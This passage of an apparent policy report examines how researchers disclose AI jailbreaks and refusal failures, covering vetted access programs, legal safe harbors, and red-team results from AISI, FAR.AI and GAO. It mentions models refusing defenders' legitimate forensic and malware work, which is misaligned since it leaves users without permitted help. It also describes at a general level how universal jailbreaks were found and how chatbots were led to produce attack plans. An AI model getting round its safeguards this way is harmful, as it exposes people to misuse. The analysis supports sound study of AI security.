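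| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The student sends the full report, including the prompts, to all three developers and to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. It says the student will publish on day 90. |
| 3 | Alder and Birch reply. Cedar doesn't. |
| 10 | The coordination center reaches someone at Cedar. |
| 21 | Alder adds a classifier and asks the student to test it. The original wording fails, but a variation sometimes works, so the student reports that too. |
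| 45 | Birch decides against a fix, because it would stop too many customers from repairing their own code. |
| 60 | Cedar trains its next version to refuse. Older copies stay as they were. |
| 90 | The student publishes the results without the prompts. |

The published version lists the models and their versions, the types of request, the success rates and the date of each reply, and explains what each developer did. The student leaves out the wording, the variation and the exploits, and keeps them private after day 90 because they still work on Cedar's old model and Birch's current one.

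All developers are told about a refusal failure on the same day, so none can use the warning to embarrass a slower rival. Posting a short notice in the first week, as Project Zero would have done, seems unwise here because the events of June 2026 showed how much damage a vague claim about a jailbreak can do before people agree on how serious it is.

Birch's decision might well be right, and publication lets outsiders judge it. The decision shouldn't delay publication, or any developer could keep a result secret by declining to fix the failure. The student should publish earlier if attackers are already using the technique or someone else posts it, because secrecy then mostly protects the developers' reputations.

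### Should protection depend on telling the developer first?

A developer has good reason to want to hear about a refusal failure first. It has the logs and controls the classifier, and only it can deploy a fix for a hosted model. It can also test whether the finding is as alarming as it looks.

Amazon's finding shows that a rule requiring researchers to warn the developer first may achieve little. The account by Herrera and Nolan suggests that Amazon did tell Anthropic first, but the government acted so quickly that Anthropic had almost no time to respond. On June 12 Anthropic told officials that other models could do the same thing, a claim that is hard to check in a few hours.

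A rule could make researchers wait before telling anyone besides the developer. That would be fine for newspapers but bad for governments, because someone who honestly believes that attackers are about to use a jailbreak against hospitals shouldn't have to wait 90 days to warn the authorities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated. Anthropic may well have been right, but someone who disagrees with a developer needs to be able to report the problem to someone else.

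A researcher who tells the company first can also lose their account or face a legal threat. In spring 2024, two researchers told the lock maker Securam that they had found ways to open electronic safes. When they planned to speak at a conference that year, a company representative threatened to refer the matter to its lawyers for "trade libel". According to Schneier on Security, they kept quiet until they had free legal help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, and spoke in 2025.

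A safe harbor should therefore require researchers to give the developer a fair chance to respond before they publish, but let them report confidentially to a coordinator or a responsible government agency at any time. Whoever goes to the government should send the developer the same evidence on the same day. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. Those conditions make it hard for a developer to fix or rebut a finding.

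It matters who in government gets the report. Amazon's warning reached the Treasury Secretary. A coordinator would normally first check the claim and look for duplicates. Sending the warning to a coordinator would have put a technical review before the decision, though it might not have changed the outcome, given Anthropic's other quarrels with the administration.

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but it isn't clear that it covers refusal failures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested Fable 5's safeguards, wasn't included, according to *Policy Pulse*. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks, but the company will presumably decide which ones are significant.

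### Can a program require silence?

Some bug bounties make researchers agree to confidentiality before they can submit a report, and the agreement may never expire. Kendra Albert, a technology lawyer, argued in a 2025 talk at the USENIX Security conference that such terms undermine coordinated disclosure, because the company gets the report while the researcher gives up the publication deadline that would have pushed the company to fix the flaw. Albert wants companies and bounty platforms to ban these agreements.

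Schneier praised the talk in November 2025 and repeated his 2007 statement that private reporting remains a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat". CISA and its partners likewise advise companies to avoid blanket nondisclosure agreements and to check that any outside bounty platform they use doesn't impose them.

AI developers have a better argument for secrecy than most software companies. It may never be safe to publish a jailbreak, because a variation may work on next year's model and an attacker can use the prompt without further work. Anthropic's biology program requires a nondisclosure agreement, but joining such a program is voluntary, and it's hard to see what the public would gain from reading a prompt that gets a model to help with a biological weapon.

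But a nondisclosure agreement can cover far more than the prompt. If the student in the example had signed one with Alder, it could have prevented any warning to Birch and Cedar, leaving their users exposed. Alder would have had little commercial reason to warn them itself. Software has this problem too when companies share code, but jailbreaks seem especially likely to work across competing products.

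When refusal failures go unpublished, it is also impossible to tell a developer that fixes jailbreaks in a week from one that ignores them for a year. A customer choosing between two models would want to know this, and so would a regulator.

The best compromise is to treat prompts and results differently. A program can reasonably ask researchers to keep working prompts private, even permanently, but it shouldn't stop them from warning other affected developers or from publishing the result and the developer's response after a fixed period. A company can attach stricter terms to payment or special access, but it shouldn't make them a condition of its promise not to sue, because a researcher who refused the money would then lose the legal protection too.

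### A court order against published iPhone research

Researchers who follow all of these rules may still have to take their work down. On June 18, 2026, a security company called Paradigm Shift published an exploit for the startup code in some older iPhone chips, which Apple can't patch. According to the blog HackingPassion, Paradigm Shift had coordinated the publication with Apple. A different company, Magnet Forensics, which sells tools for examining phones, sued.

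Magnet said the exploit was its own. One of Paradigm Shift's researchers, Mario Del Gaudio, had worked for Magnet until November 2024 on a secret way into iPhones, and Magnet alleged that he had taken its trade secrets with him. Cult of Mac reports that Magnet sent several letters demanding that Paradigm Shift stop, then sued on July 7. Paradigm Shift says the research was independent. On July 21 Judge Victoria Calvert, of the federal court in Atlanta, ordered the defendants to remove the article and code within two days. She had made a preliminary finding that Magnet was likely to win on its trade secret and contract claims.

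The exploit had been online for nearly five weeks by then, so anyone who wanted a copy had probably made one. *Policy Pulse* notes that existing safe harbors wouldn't have helped, because they deal with anti-hacking laws, not trade secrets. Apple's cooperation wouldn't have helped either, since Apple can't waive another company's claims.

Someone who finds a jailbreak through an ordinary account faces much less risk, because they haven't had access to anyone's secrets. The risk is greater for people who once tested models inside a developer, or signed a nondisclosure agreement for a private bounty, and later publish something similar. They should read their old contracts before starting a new project and keep dated notes showing how they found each jailbreak.

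## How pre-approval schemes vet researchers

Private bounties are one of several arrangements in which a company or government approves researchers before they start. Approval may give a researcher access to a model that refuses fewer requests, permission to try to bypass a model's refusals, or legal protection, but getting one of these doesn't mean getting the others.

OpenAI advised suspended users that they could regain access by joining its vetted program. The program suits defenders who want help with exploits and keep running into filters, but it doesn't give permission to test the filters, which is what someone suspended for testing them needs.

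### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Project Glasswing

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it expected to block penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), exploit development and bug bounty work on that model until it could better limit access to "known good actors". It already had two programs for vetted users of other models. Project Glasswing began in April for a small group of organizations that secured the most critical software. It gave them Anthropic's most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and later Mythos 5, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The Cyber Verification Program eased the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models for other security professionals.

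Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 6, 2026) divided the program into three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorized penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
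| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand | None |

For current models, members of Project Glasswing move into Specialized Access without a new review. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every other applicant for that tier.

Individuals show a passport or similar photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a company called Persona holds the images. Anthropic can view the records but doesn't copy the images. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number, and those applying for Red Team Access must show that they do this work competently. A testing firm can do so with one recent credit in the public CVE catalog for finding a flaw. A small firm with no such credit or accreditation needs a year-old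 business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent test report, contract or client reference.

Almost everyone in the program must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Only organizations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models are excused. The retention requirement could worry a researcher whose requests describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

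Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. The classifiers still sometimes block permitted work. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an approval email from September, before the tiers existed, was stricter in some ways. It approved only the uses the applicant had described, and the safeguards still blocked things like servers for controlling hacked machines.

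The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons the company might reject an organization. Anthropic may be unable to confirm the organization's identity, or may worry that a government could force it to hand over access. The company is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible criteria for deciding who gets a powerful hacking tool, but they reveal little about whether an applicant can design a good test of refusals.

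The program's rules don't describe an appeal process. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. A separate Anthropic page mentions reviewing identity records for an appeal, but it covers identity checks in general. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

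OpenAI now runs Trusted Access for Cyber under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says some may have Red access as an exception.

The benefit also depends on the model. An individual with Blue access gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but still faces the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models. Anthropic is more generous to individuals in this respect, because its lowest tier includes Mythos 5.2.

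An individual applicant must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* asks organizations for extra identification and details of the planned work. The company says it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse, and it gives no target for review time. Approval doesn't include zero data retention, under which OpenAI would not store a customer's requests, so anyone who needs that has to arrange it separately.

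Users may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also bans dual-use work that has a malicious purpose or exceeds the permission given. Even users in the Red tier still get some refusals. Someone who fails the identity check may get another try. OpenAI says its support staff can't override the decision or give details of the checks if the account stays ineligible.

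### Invited bounties

Among the schemes that require approval, only private bounties clearly allow researchers to try to bypass a model's refusals. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties both cover biology, not hacking.

OpenAI (2026) asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and takes only people with an existing ChatGPT account. It accepts applications continuously but doesn't say when it will decide. For an earlier round, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), it also invited people from a list of trusted biology testers. Participants had to write one prompt that made the model answer five forbidden questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The nondisclosure agreement covered every prompt, answer and finding. The program had no appeal process, but applicants who missed the initial group remained eligible for later ones.

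Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful biology questions and uses its own criteria to judge how much a jailbreak reveals. Testers may say publicly that they take part, but may not describe the classifiers or name other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely keep, share or publish everything they submit. Testers may use their provided account only for authorized attacks on the safeguards, so it can't replace a research subscription.

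Someone who studies hacking refusals would get little from either bounty, but can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic's separate program.

### Whose refusals an approved researcher meets

A test of refusals can mislead if the researcher uses a less restricted model than the public does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that in August 2026, Blue access removed the filters that screened requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher with that access could have tested how the model's training led it to respond, but not the protections on the public version. Testing a cyber model would be much more misleading, because GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent of OpenAI's sensitive test requests, while the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all of them.

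To avoid this mistake, approved researchers have to know their program's settings. In OpenAI's Codex app for programmers, the Daybreak switch is off by default, so users get the standard refusals until they turn it on. In the programming interface, however, a request from an approved project that didn't specify a level of access used to get the highest one available. OpenAI changed this starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, so anyone testing an older model from an approved project should explicitly request standard safeguards.

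Anthropic's settings depend on the type of account. On Pro and Max subscriptions, approved access turns on automatically, and Anthropic describes no way to turn it off. Customers of the Console, Anthropic's service for programmers, assign approved access to particular workspaces. They can't assign it to the default workspace, which therefore keeps the same safeguards as the public's. The program doesn't cover Fable, so approved researchers should face the same classifiers there as everyone else.

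The safest design is to test refusals from an account outside the pre-approval program and to say so in the paper. Anthropic treats a person's Claude and Console accounts as separate organizations, and approval for one doesn't carry over to the other. A researcher could therefore measure refusals with the unapproved account and, if their tier allows it, use the approved one to study whether an exploit works.

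That solves the measurement problem but doesn't give permission for the test. Anthropic's usage policy still applies in full to approved users, and it has prohibited jailbreaking without prior authorization. OpenAI's rule about systems that a user has permission to test also suggests that approval isn't enough, because OpenAI owns the model and approval to use Daybreak doesn't mention attacking OpenAI's own safeguards. A researcher who wants that permission should ask for it in writing.

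### Approval and legal protection

Neither company promises in its access program not to sue, and approval can add to an organization's legal duties. Under OpenAI's August 2026 terms for organizations in Trusted Access for Cyber, a false or outdated answer on the application form was a material breach of contract. OpenAI could, at its sole discretion, suspend access without a refund and pursue every available legal remedy. If someone else claimed damages because a customer had used its access in violation of the terms, the customer had to cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability didn't apply.

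These terms are nearly the opposite of a safe harbor, though they make sense for a company that provides a hacking tool, since an approved user could do a lot of damage. At most, approval would help show that OpenAI had allowed a customer to use its servers for the described work.

### An independent researcher applies

Suppose Nadia has no employer and lives on bug bounty payments. She wants to find out how often models refuse to write exploits and, when they comply, whether the exploits work. She applies to both companies.

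At Anthropic she can seek only Defense Access, and she needs a paid plan. Her application could fail, or succeed without helping her, at several points:

1. She has to choose between verifying as an individual and as a business, and apply from the account she will use. She can't edit or cancel the application once she submits it.
2. The name on her evidence must match her ID. Anthropic prefers links that it can check independently, and says a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. If she reports flaws under a pseudonym, she'll have to connect it to her legal name.
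3. She has to describe her work. Finding flaws for bug bounties fits Defense Access, but developing exploits belongs to Red Team Access, and testing Claude's refusals isn't on the list for any tier. If she mentions only the bounties, she may be approved for work that leaves out her study.
4. After approval, she may lose access if she takes on a client. Independent bug bounty work counts as internal use. Security work for a customer needs separate approval, and doing it without that approval is grounds for removal.

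An individual researcher who applies should hear back within about two days and, if rejected, can try again after a week. She could also set up a company and apply for Red Team Access, but the company would need proof of competence, background checks, controlled devices and restrictions on outgoing network traffic, which is a lot for one person to arrange.

OpenAI offers her only Daybreak Blue, which isn't available in every region. Before OpenAI will check her identity, she needs an eligible paid plan and a physical security key that meets its standard. A passkey saved on her phone doesn't count, and OpenAI currently rejects two TrustKey models. If she loses all her keys and recovery codes, she may permanently lose her account, including any unrelated research in it.

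Applicants must then pass an identity check, which doesn't guarantee approval. If they permanently fail it, OpenAI's support staff can't tell them why, so they won't know what to correct. OpenAI has also removed some approved individuals from Blue after an error in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to restore their access.

If both companies approve her, she still gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so she can count refusals there, but the approval doesn't help with the exploits. On Opus 5.5, her Max subscription now has fewer safeguards than the public gets, so she can't use that account to count refusals. Neither company has given her permission to jailbreak anything. She could have done the refusal count just as well from ordinary accounts, with the same legal risk.

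### Approval by governments

Governments have begun to approve people too. In June 2026, US officials asked OpenAI to limit the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved. OpenAI told the government who its early testers were, and the White House cleared a wider release on July 8. *Policy Pulse* noted that independent security researchers weren't among the vetted defenders with early access. The government's approval covered only use of the model, not permission to attack its refusals or legal protection for doing so.

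The UK has proposed making approval a condition of legal protection. According to *Policy Pulse* in June 2026, the planned defense to the Computer Misuse Act would protect only UK nationals who hold an active chartership, which is a professional title from the UK Cyber Security Council. It would cover only scanning, which means checking other people's systems for signs of a flaw. The draft excludes bug bounty hunters, independent researchers and work done by AI agents. A July issue of *Policy Pulse*, citing advocates for researchers, lists proof-of-concept development as another exclusion.

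The bulletin reports that the defense would cover roughly 300 of 69,600 professionals, or about 0.4 percent. It attributes the figure to an analysis presented at CyberUK 2026, a government security conference, and cites coverage in Computer Weekly and TechTimes. The 300 is presumably so low because few people hold the title, and it could grow if more applied. The 69,600 are security professionals in general, though the bulletin's headline calls them researchers, and many of them probably never scan a stranger's system. The share of people needing the defense who would get it could therefore differ a lot from 0.4 percent. However many people qualified, the defense would still cover only scanning.

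That restriction probably keeps the defense from covering refusal tests, even by a chartered British researcher, because sending a chatbot forbidden requests isn't scanning in any ordinary sense. Nadia wouldn't qualify in the first place, because she is an independent researcher without the chartered title.

The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the Act, has proposed a defense that depends on four factors: whether the benefits outweighed the harm, whether the work was proportionate, what the person intended and whether they were competent. According to *Policy Pulse*, the campaign was still pressing for this defense at CyberUK. A professional title could help prove competence, but intent and proportionality depend on what the person did.

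The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models, with access that outsiders can't apply for. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-5.6 before release, and AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. According to SecurityBrief UK, OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so they could evaluate the model's abilities and safeguards. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised selected government partners more early access after the dispute over Fable 5.

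AISI therefore gets both early or less restricted models and permission to attack the safeguards, which company programs usually offer separately. It can also test a model before the public depends on it. But the developers supply this access, and these arrangements don't extend it to independent researchers who want to repeat the work.

Public results aren't guaranteed either. OpenAI disclosed the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks in the report it published with the model, and AISI publishes its own detailed evaluations. The American center had completed more than 40 public evaluations, but officials told it to stop publishing them after a presidential order in June. *Policy Pulse* reports that the assessments moved into a classified process.

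On July 7, 2026, the European Commission presented a plan that includes a "European blueprint for structured access" to advanced AI for cybersecurity. Structured access means giving selected users controlled use of a model that isn't freely available. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, will help write the blueprint and will build a secure testing platform with the Commission's research center. According to *Policy Pulse*, the plan is a way to make operators of European critical infrastructure less dependent on American decisions about access. If that interpretation is right, the main users would be large defenders, and an independent researcher would still need permission to attack a model's refusals.

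## Pre-approval compared with protection after the fact

Whether a developer should approve researchers beforehand or judge their conduct afterward depends a lot on what the researchers ask for. A developer grants much less by promising not to sue someone for questioning a public chatbot than by letting them see how its safeguards work internally.

### The case for approving testers first

The argument for pre-approval has four premises:

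1. Attackers and researchers send the same requests.
2. Developers can't judge intent from text.
3. Vetting makes testers accountable.
4. Developers can safely give approved testers deeper access than the public gets.

Researchers and attackers send much the same requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, lists repeated attempts to chain exploits among the things that can lead the company to act against an account. A careful refusal study might consist of exactly such attempts. But a company that reviews conduct afterward can consider what people did with the answers, whereas one that reviews applications can only ask what they plan to do with them.

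The wording of a request is also a poor guide to intent. Anthropic accepted in a letter to GAO that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). Vetting establishes who someone is and perhaps whether they're competent, but it doesn't reveal intent either. An applicant can lie on a form, although lying is riskier once they have proved their identity.

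Intent is hard to judge, which is a good reason to vet people before they get dangerous answers but a weak reason to vet them before they get legal protection. A safeguard classifier has to allow or block an answer within seconds, so it helps a lot to know that the user has approval. A developer can take months to decide whether to sue, and can read the logs and the paper first.

Vetting adds some accountability, because if a working jailbreak leaks, the developer knows which approved testers had it. Ordinary accounts don't reliably identify their users. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a summary of GAO's audit, reports that the investigators used undercover personas. But a developer could get most of this accountability by having testers register their names, without deciding who may register.

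Deeper access is the best of the four arguments for pre-approval. OpenAI let AISI and four private testing organizations read the reasoning of the monitor that screens GPT-5.6's answers, and see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. OpenAI reports that this access, which real attackers don't have, let testers probe likely weak points far more systematically than ordinary product access would. Offering it to everyone would give attackers the same advantage, so developers should vet people who want it. But this doesn't justify requiring approval for researchers who pay for a normal subscription and see only what every other customer sees.

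### The case against

A developer that approves its own testers can choose people who are unlikely to embarrass it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually share non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published.

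Approved testers are not always lenient with developers. AISI depended on OpenAI for its access to GPT-5.6 and still reported universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI then disclosed. But OpenAI wrote the account that most people have read, and few others could check it. *Policy Pulse* noted that neither CISA nor American defenders in general had the same access as AISI.

Requiring approval also shuts out people who might find different flaws. Programs should admit more applicants, as supporters of pre-approval can argue, but reviewers would still have to recognize good testers in advance. GAO used common techniques to get past the safeguards of all four chatbots it tested, so testers may not need a long record of jailbreaking.

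Delay matters because models change quickly. FAR.AI tested four companies' newest models in the week of June 29, 2026. By the week of July 13, three of those companies had newer models available, and FAR.AI tested again. A two-week review would have taken up all the time between the two rounds of tests. Pre-approval can be faster, however, for testers who already have it. OpenAI's private testers got access to GPT-5.6 on June 3, five weeks before its general release.

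Applicants also have to prove their identity to a company they may criticize. Ordinary accounts already have limited privacy. According to VKTR, Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers Fable 5 even when customers reach it through another company. Approval adds a verified legal name to those records, which matters most to researchers who use pseudonyms and to those in countries where the police investigate people who publicize security problems.

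One objection to pre-approval is that attackers don't apply for it. This matters less for programs that control access, because approving some people lets the developer be stricter with everyone else. It is a good objection to making legal protection depend on approval, because criminals care little about a promise not to sue.

### What permission the testers had

Four tests from 2026 give some idea of what each approach can find. Developers cooperated with two of them, a bug bounty on Fable 5 before its release and AISI's work on GPT-5.6. The other two were GAO's covert tests and FAR.AI's comparison of several companies' models, described in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026).

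| Test | Developer's permission | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 bounty | Yes, through the bounty | The model before its public release |
| AISI on GPT-5.6 | Yes | The monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policy, and live classifier labels |
| FAR.AI | None mentioned | The developers' programming interfaces (APIs) |
| GAO | None mentioned, and the tests were covert | Individual subscriber accounts |

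FAR.AI had worked for leading developers, so it wasn't a complete outsider, and it sent the companies an unredacted report before publishing. The companies might have responded less favorably to an unknown researcher who had run the same attacks. Senator Maggie Hassan's request gave GAO a public mandate, but a senator can't consent on behalf of a developer.

### What approved testers found

The Fable 5 bounty involved over 1,000 hours of testing and found no universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Separate outside testers found no critical way around the safeguards either. This is decent evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but it would be stronger with the number of testers, because 1,000 hours could mean ten people working for weeks or several hundred trying for an afternoon.

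Anthropic also acknowledged that AISI had made early progress toward a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. One group of approved testers therefore got further than another. The bounty result is compatible with the narrow failure Amazon found a few days after the launch, because the bounty result concerned universal jailbreaks.

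The meaning of "universal" varies between tests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes an earlier bounty in which the company invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The 183 active participants each had a list of ten forbidden questions, and a jailbreak counted as universal only if it got detailed answers to all ten. A participant who got detailed answers to nine would have found a serious weakness, but the result would still have added to the evidence that no universal jailbreak existed.

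AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 were much worse news for the developer. AISI tested the safeguards in several rounds, and although OpenAI improved them between rounds, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and seemed to leave its hacking ability intact.

OpenAI had searched for such weaknesses itself, running automated attacks for the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a standard AI chip. It then used CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, to test the best universal jailbreak it had found. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0 percent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 percent without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0 percent of the time at first and never after OpenAI strengthened them. AISI's success despite this effort is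 a strong argument for outside testing.

The hours AISI needed are a poor estimate of how long an attacker would need, because AISI could see how the safeguards were reacting. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks before launch, and AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

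### What testers found without approval

FAR.AI took 67 known techniques, most adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. There were 360 forbidden requests in five areas, including hacking. To save money, FAR.AI tried every attack on a few requests first and ran only the successful ones on the rest. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one area.

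| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

These totals cover all five areas, so they don't measure hacking refusals alone. The automated grader also missed about 24 percent of the real jailbreaks in a hand-checked sample, though it rarely raised false alarms. Neither problem is big enough to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

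FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol probably doesn't contradict AISI's findings. FAR.AI tested the model the week after OpenAI had worked to block AISI's jailbreaks, and it left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which Timm and colleagues say can work especially well against the strongest safeguards. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a model that AISI had jailbroken in six hours. Approved testers seem to have an advantage against well-defended models, but the two organizations differed in method as well as access, so nobody can tell how much of the advantage came from approval.

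FAR.AI's advantage was that it could compare four companies. It tested them all in the same way and published the names of those that did badly. A developer with weak safeguards has little reason to approve such a study. If FAR.AI had needed consent from all four, the public might never have seen the comparison.

GAO's tests are useful evidence about covert testing, although they concerned bombs and physical attacks on the electrical grid rather than hacking. The investigators randomly assigned two chatbots to each subject and tested each chatbot once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Brinsa reports that the investigators' prepared prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised, and each chatbot gave them a workable attack plan in less than 12 hours. They had planned to give up after 24 working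 hours.

GAO checked the plans by consulting experts and visiting the suggested places. Some details were wrong, such as the position of roads. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that only three fell short of its current policy. GAO still considered the information from each platform viable for planning an attack, so a developer that grades answers one at a time may miss the risk they pose together.

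GAO ran its test only once per chatbot, so the results can't show how often the safeguards fail, and it didn't reveal which company's chatbot produced which result. The companies said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings, which is a drawback of testing in secret, although GAO shared results with companies that asked.

Unlike approved testing, covert testing can measure how a developer responds to suspicious activity by a stranger. One company suspended GAO's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. Anthropic lists testing its monitoring among the aims of its standing bounty, but the company already knows that bounty participants are attacking, so the bounty can't show whether it would notice an attack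 it didn't expect.

### Defenders' complaints

Security professionals also complain that refusals get in the way of their own work. They have a stake in the matter, and their accounts mostly lack figures. In *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) writes that models refuse to untangle malware or explain a working exploit, so analysts have to go back to doing it by hand. Bianco argues that attackers avoid this problem because they can choose an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

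Bianco's main example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work, so staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed their response. Bianco's account is second-hand but agrees with Alex Goller's. Bianco adds that Hugging Face could switch only because hosting such models is its business, and that most organizations couldn't.

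It's hard to tell how common such cases are. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were activated in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That average includes sessions unrelated to security, such as writing emails, so the rate for a security team could be many times higher. OpenAI says its hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, and admits that they can hinder harmless users. Bianco recommends that security teams record their own refusal rates. If several teams published theirs, there would be much better evidence on this question.

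The complaints support giving defenders quick and reliable access to less restricted models, which is the purpose of approval programs. They also count against slow or arbitrary approval, because the developer can no longer monitor a defender who gives up and switches to an open-weight model. They have little bearing on who should be allowed to test refusals.

### A worked example

An invented example helps show when a few approved testers would find more than a large open group. Suppose a model has one serious refusal failure. A developer could approve 20 expert testers, each with a 5 percent chance of finding it, or protect 400 ordinary testers, each with a 1 percent chance.

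If the testers work independently, the chance that at least one of *n* testers finds the failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each tester's chance. For the 20 experts, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. For the open group of 400 ordinary testers, it is 1 − 0.99^400, or about 98 percent, even though each of them is only a fifth as likely as an expert to find the failure.

That result depends heavily on the assumptions.

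| Assumption | 20 approved testers | 400 open testers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works independently with the chances above | 64% | 98% |
| Open testers copy each other, so they make only 40 separate attempts | 64% | 33% |
| Deeper access raises each approved tester's chance to 20% | 99% | 98% |
| Suspensions stop 300 of the open testers before they finish | 64% | 63% |

Copying is probably the most serious problem for the open group. Jailbreakers share techniques on forums, and a hundred people trying the same trick are not much better than one. With these chances, the open group needs at least 103 separate attempts to beat the experts. Approved testers can copy each other too. OpenAI values testing firms that have worked with it through many launches because they know its systems, but that familiarity might also lead them to look in the same places.

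Unequal access can matter even more than it does in the table. If a failure is visible only with access to the classifier's labels, open testers might have almost no chance of finding it, and adding more of them wouldn't help. But open testers can have the advantage when a failure appears only in a language none of the experts speaks.

A promise of protection might also attract impostors. Suppose it brings in ten people who wouldn't otherwise have tried, each with a 1 percent chance of finding the failure, and that they would use it instead of reporting it. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent, while choosing the open group raises the chance of an honest discovery by 34 percentage points. On these numbers, the open group is worthwhile unless an impostor's success does more than about three and a half times as much harm as an honest discovery prevents, which it might for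 a universal hacking jailbreak. Only added attackers count, since those already trying will carry on under either rule.

The developer can use both groups. If both test the model independently, they have a more than 99 percent chance of finding the failure. If the open testers copy each other, the combined chance falls to 76 percent, which is still higher than the experts' chance alone.

### Mixed designs

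The simplest mixed design protects everyone who tests the public product and follows published rules of conduct, and vets only those who want dangerous access. A student with an ordinary subscription would not need to apply to get the promise not to sue, but anyone who wanted a model with fewer refusals, or a view of the classifier's labels, would need approval. This design fits the evidence best because AISI's results depended partly on privileged access, while FAR.AI and GAO produced useful results without it. FAR.AI similarly lets anyone read its redacted report but shares the full version, on request, only with governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers.

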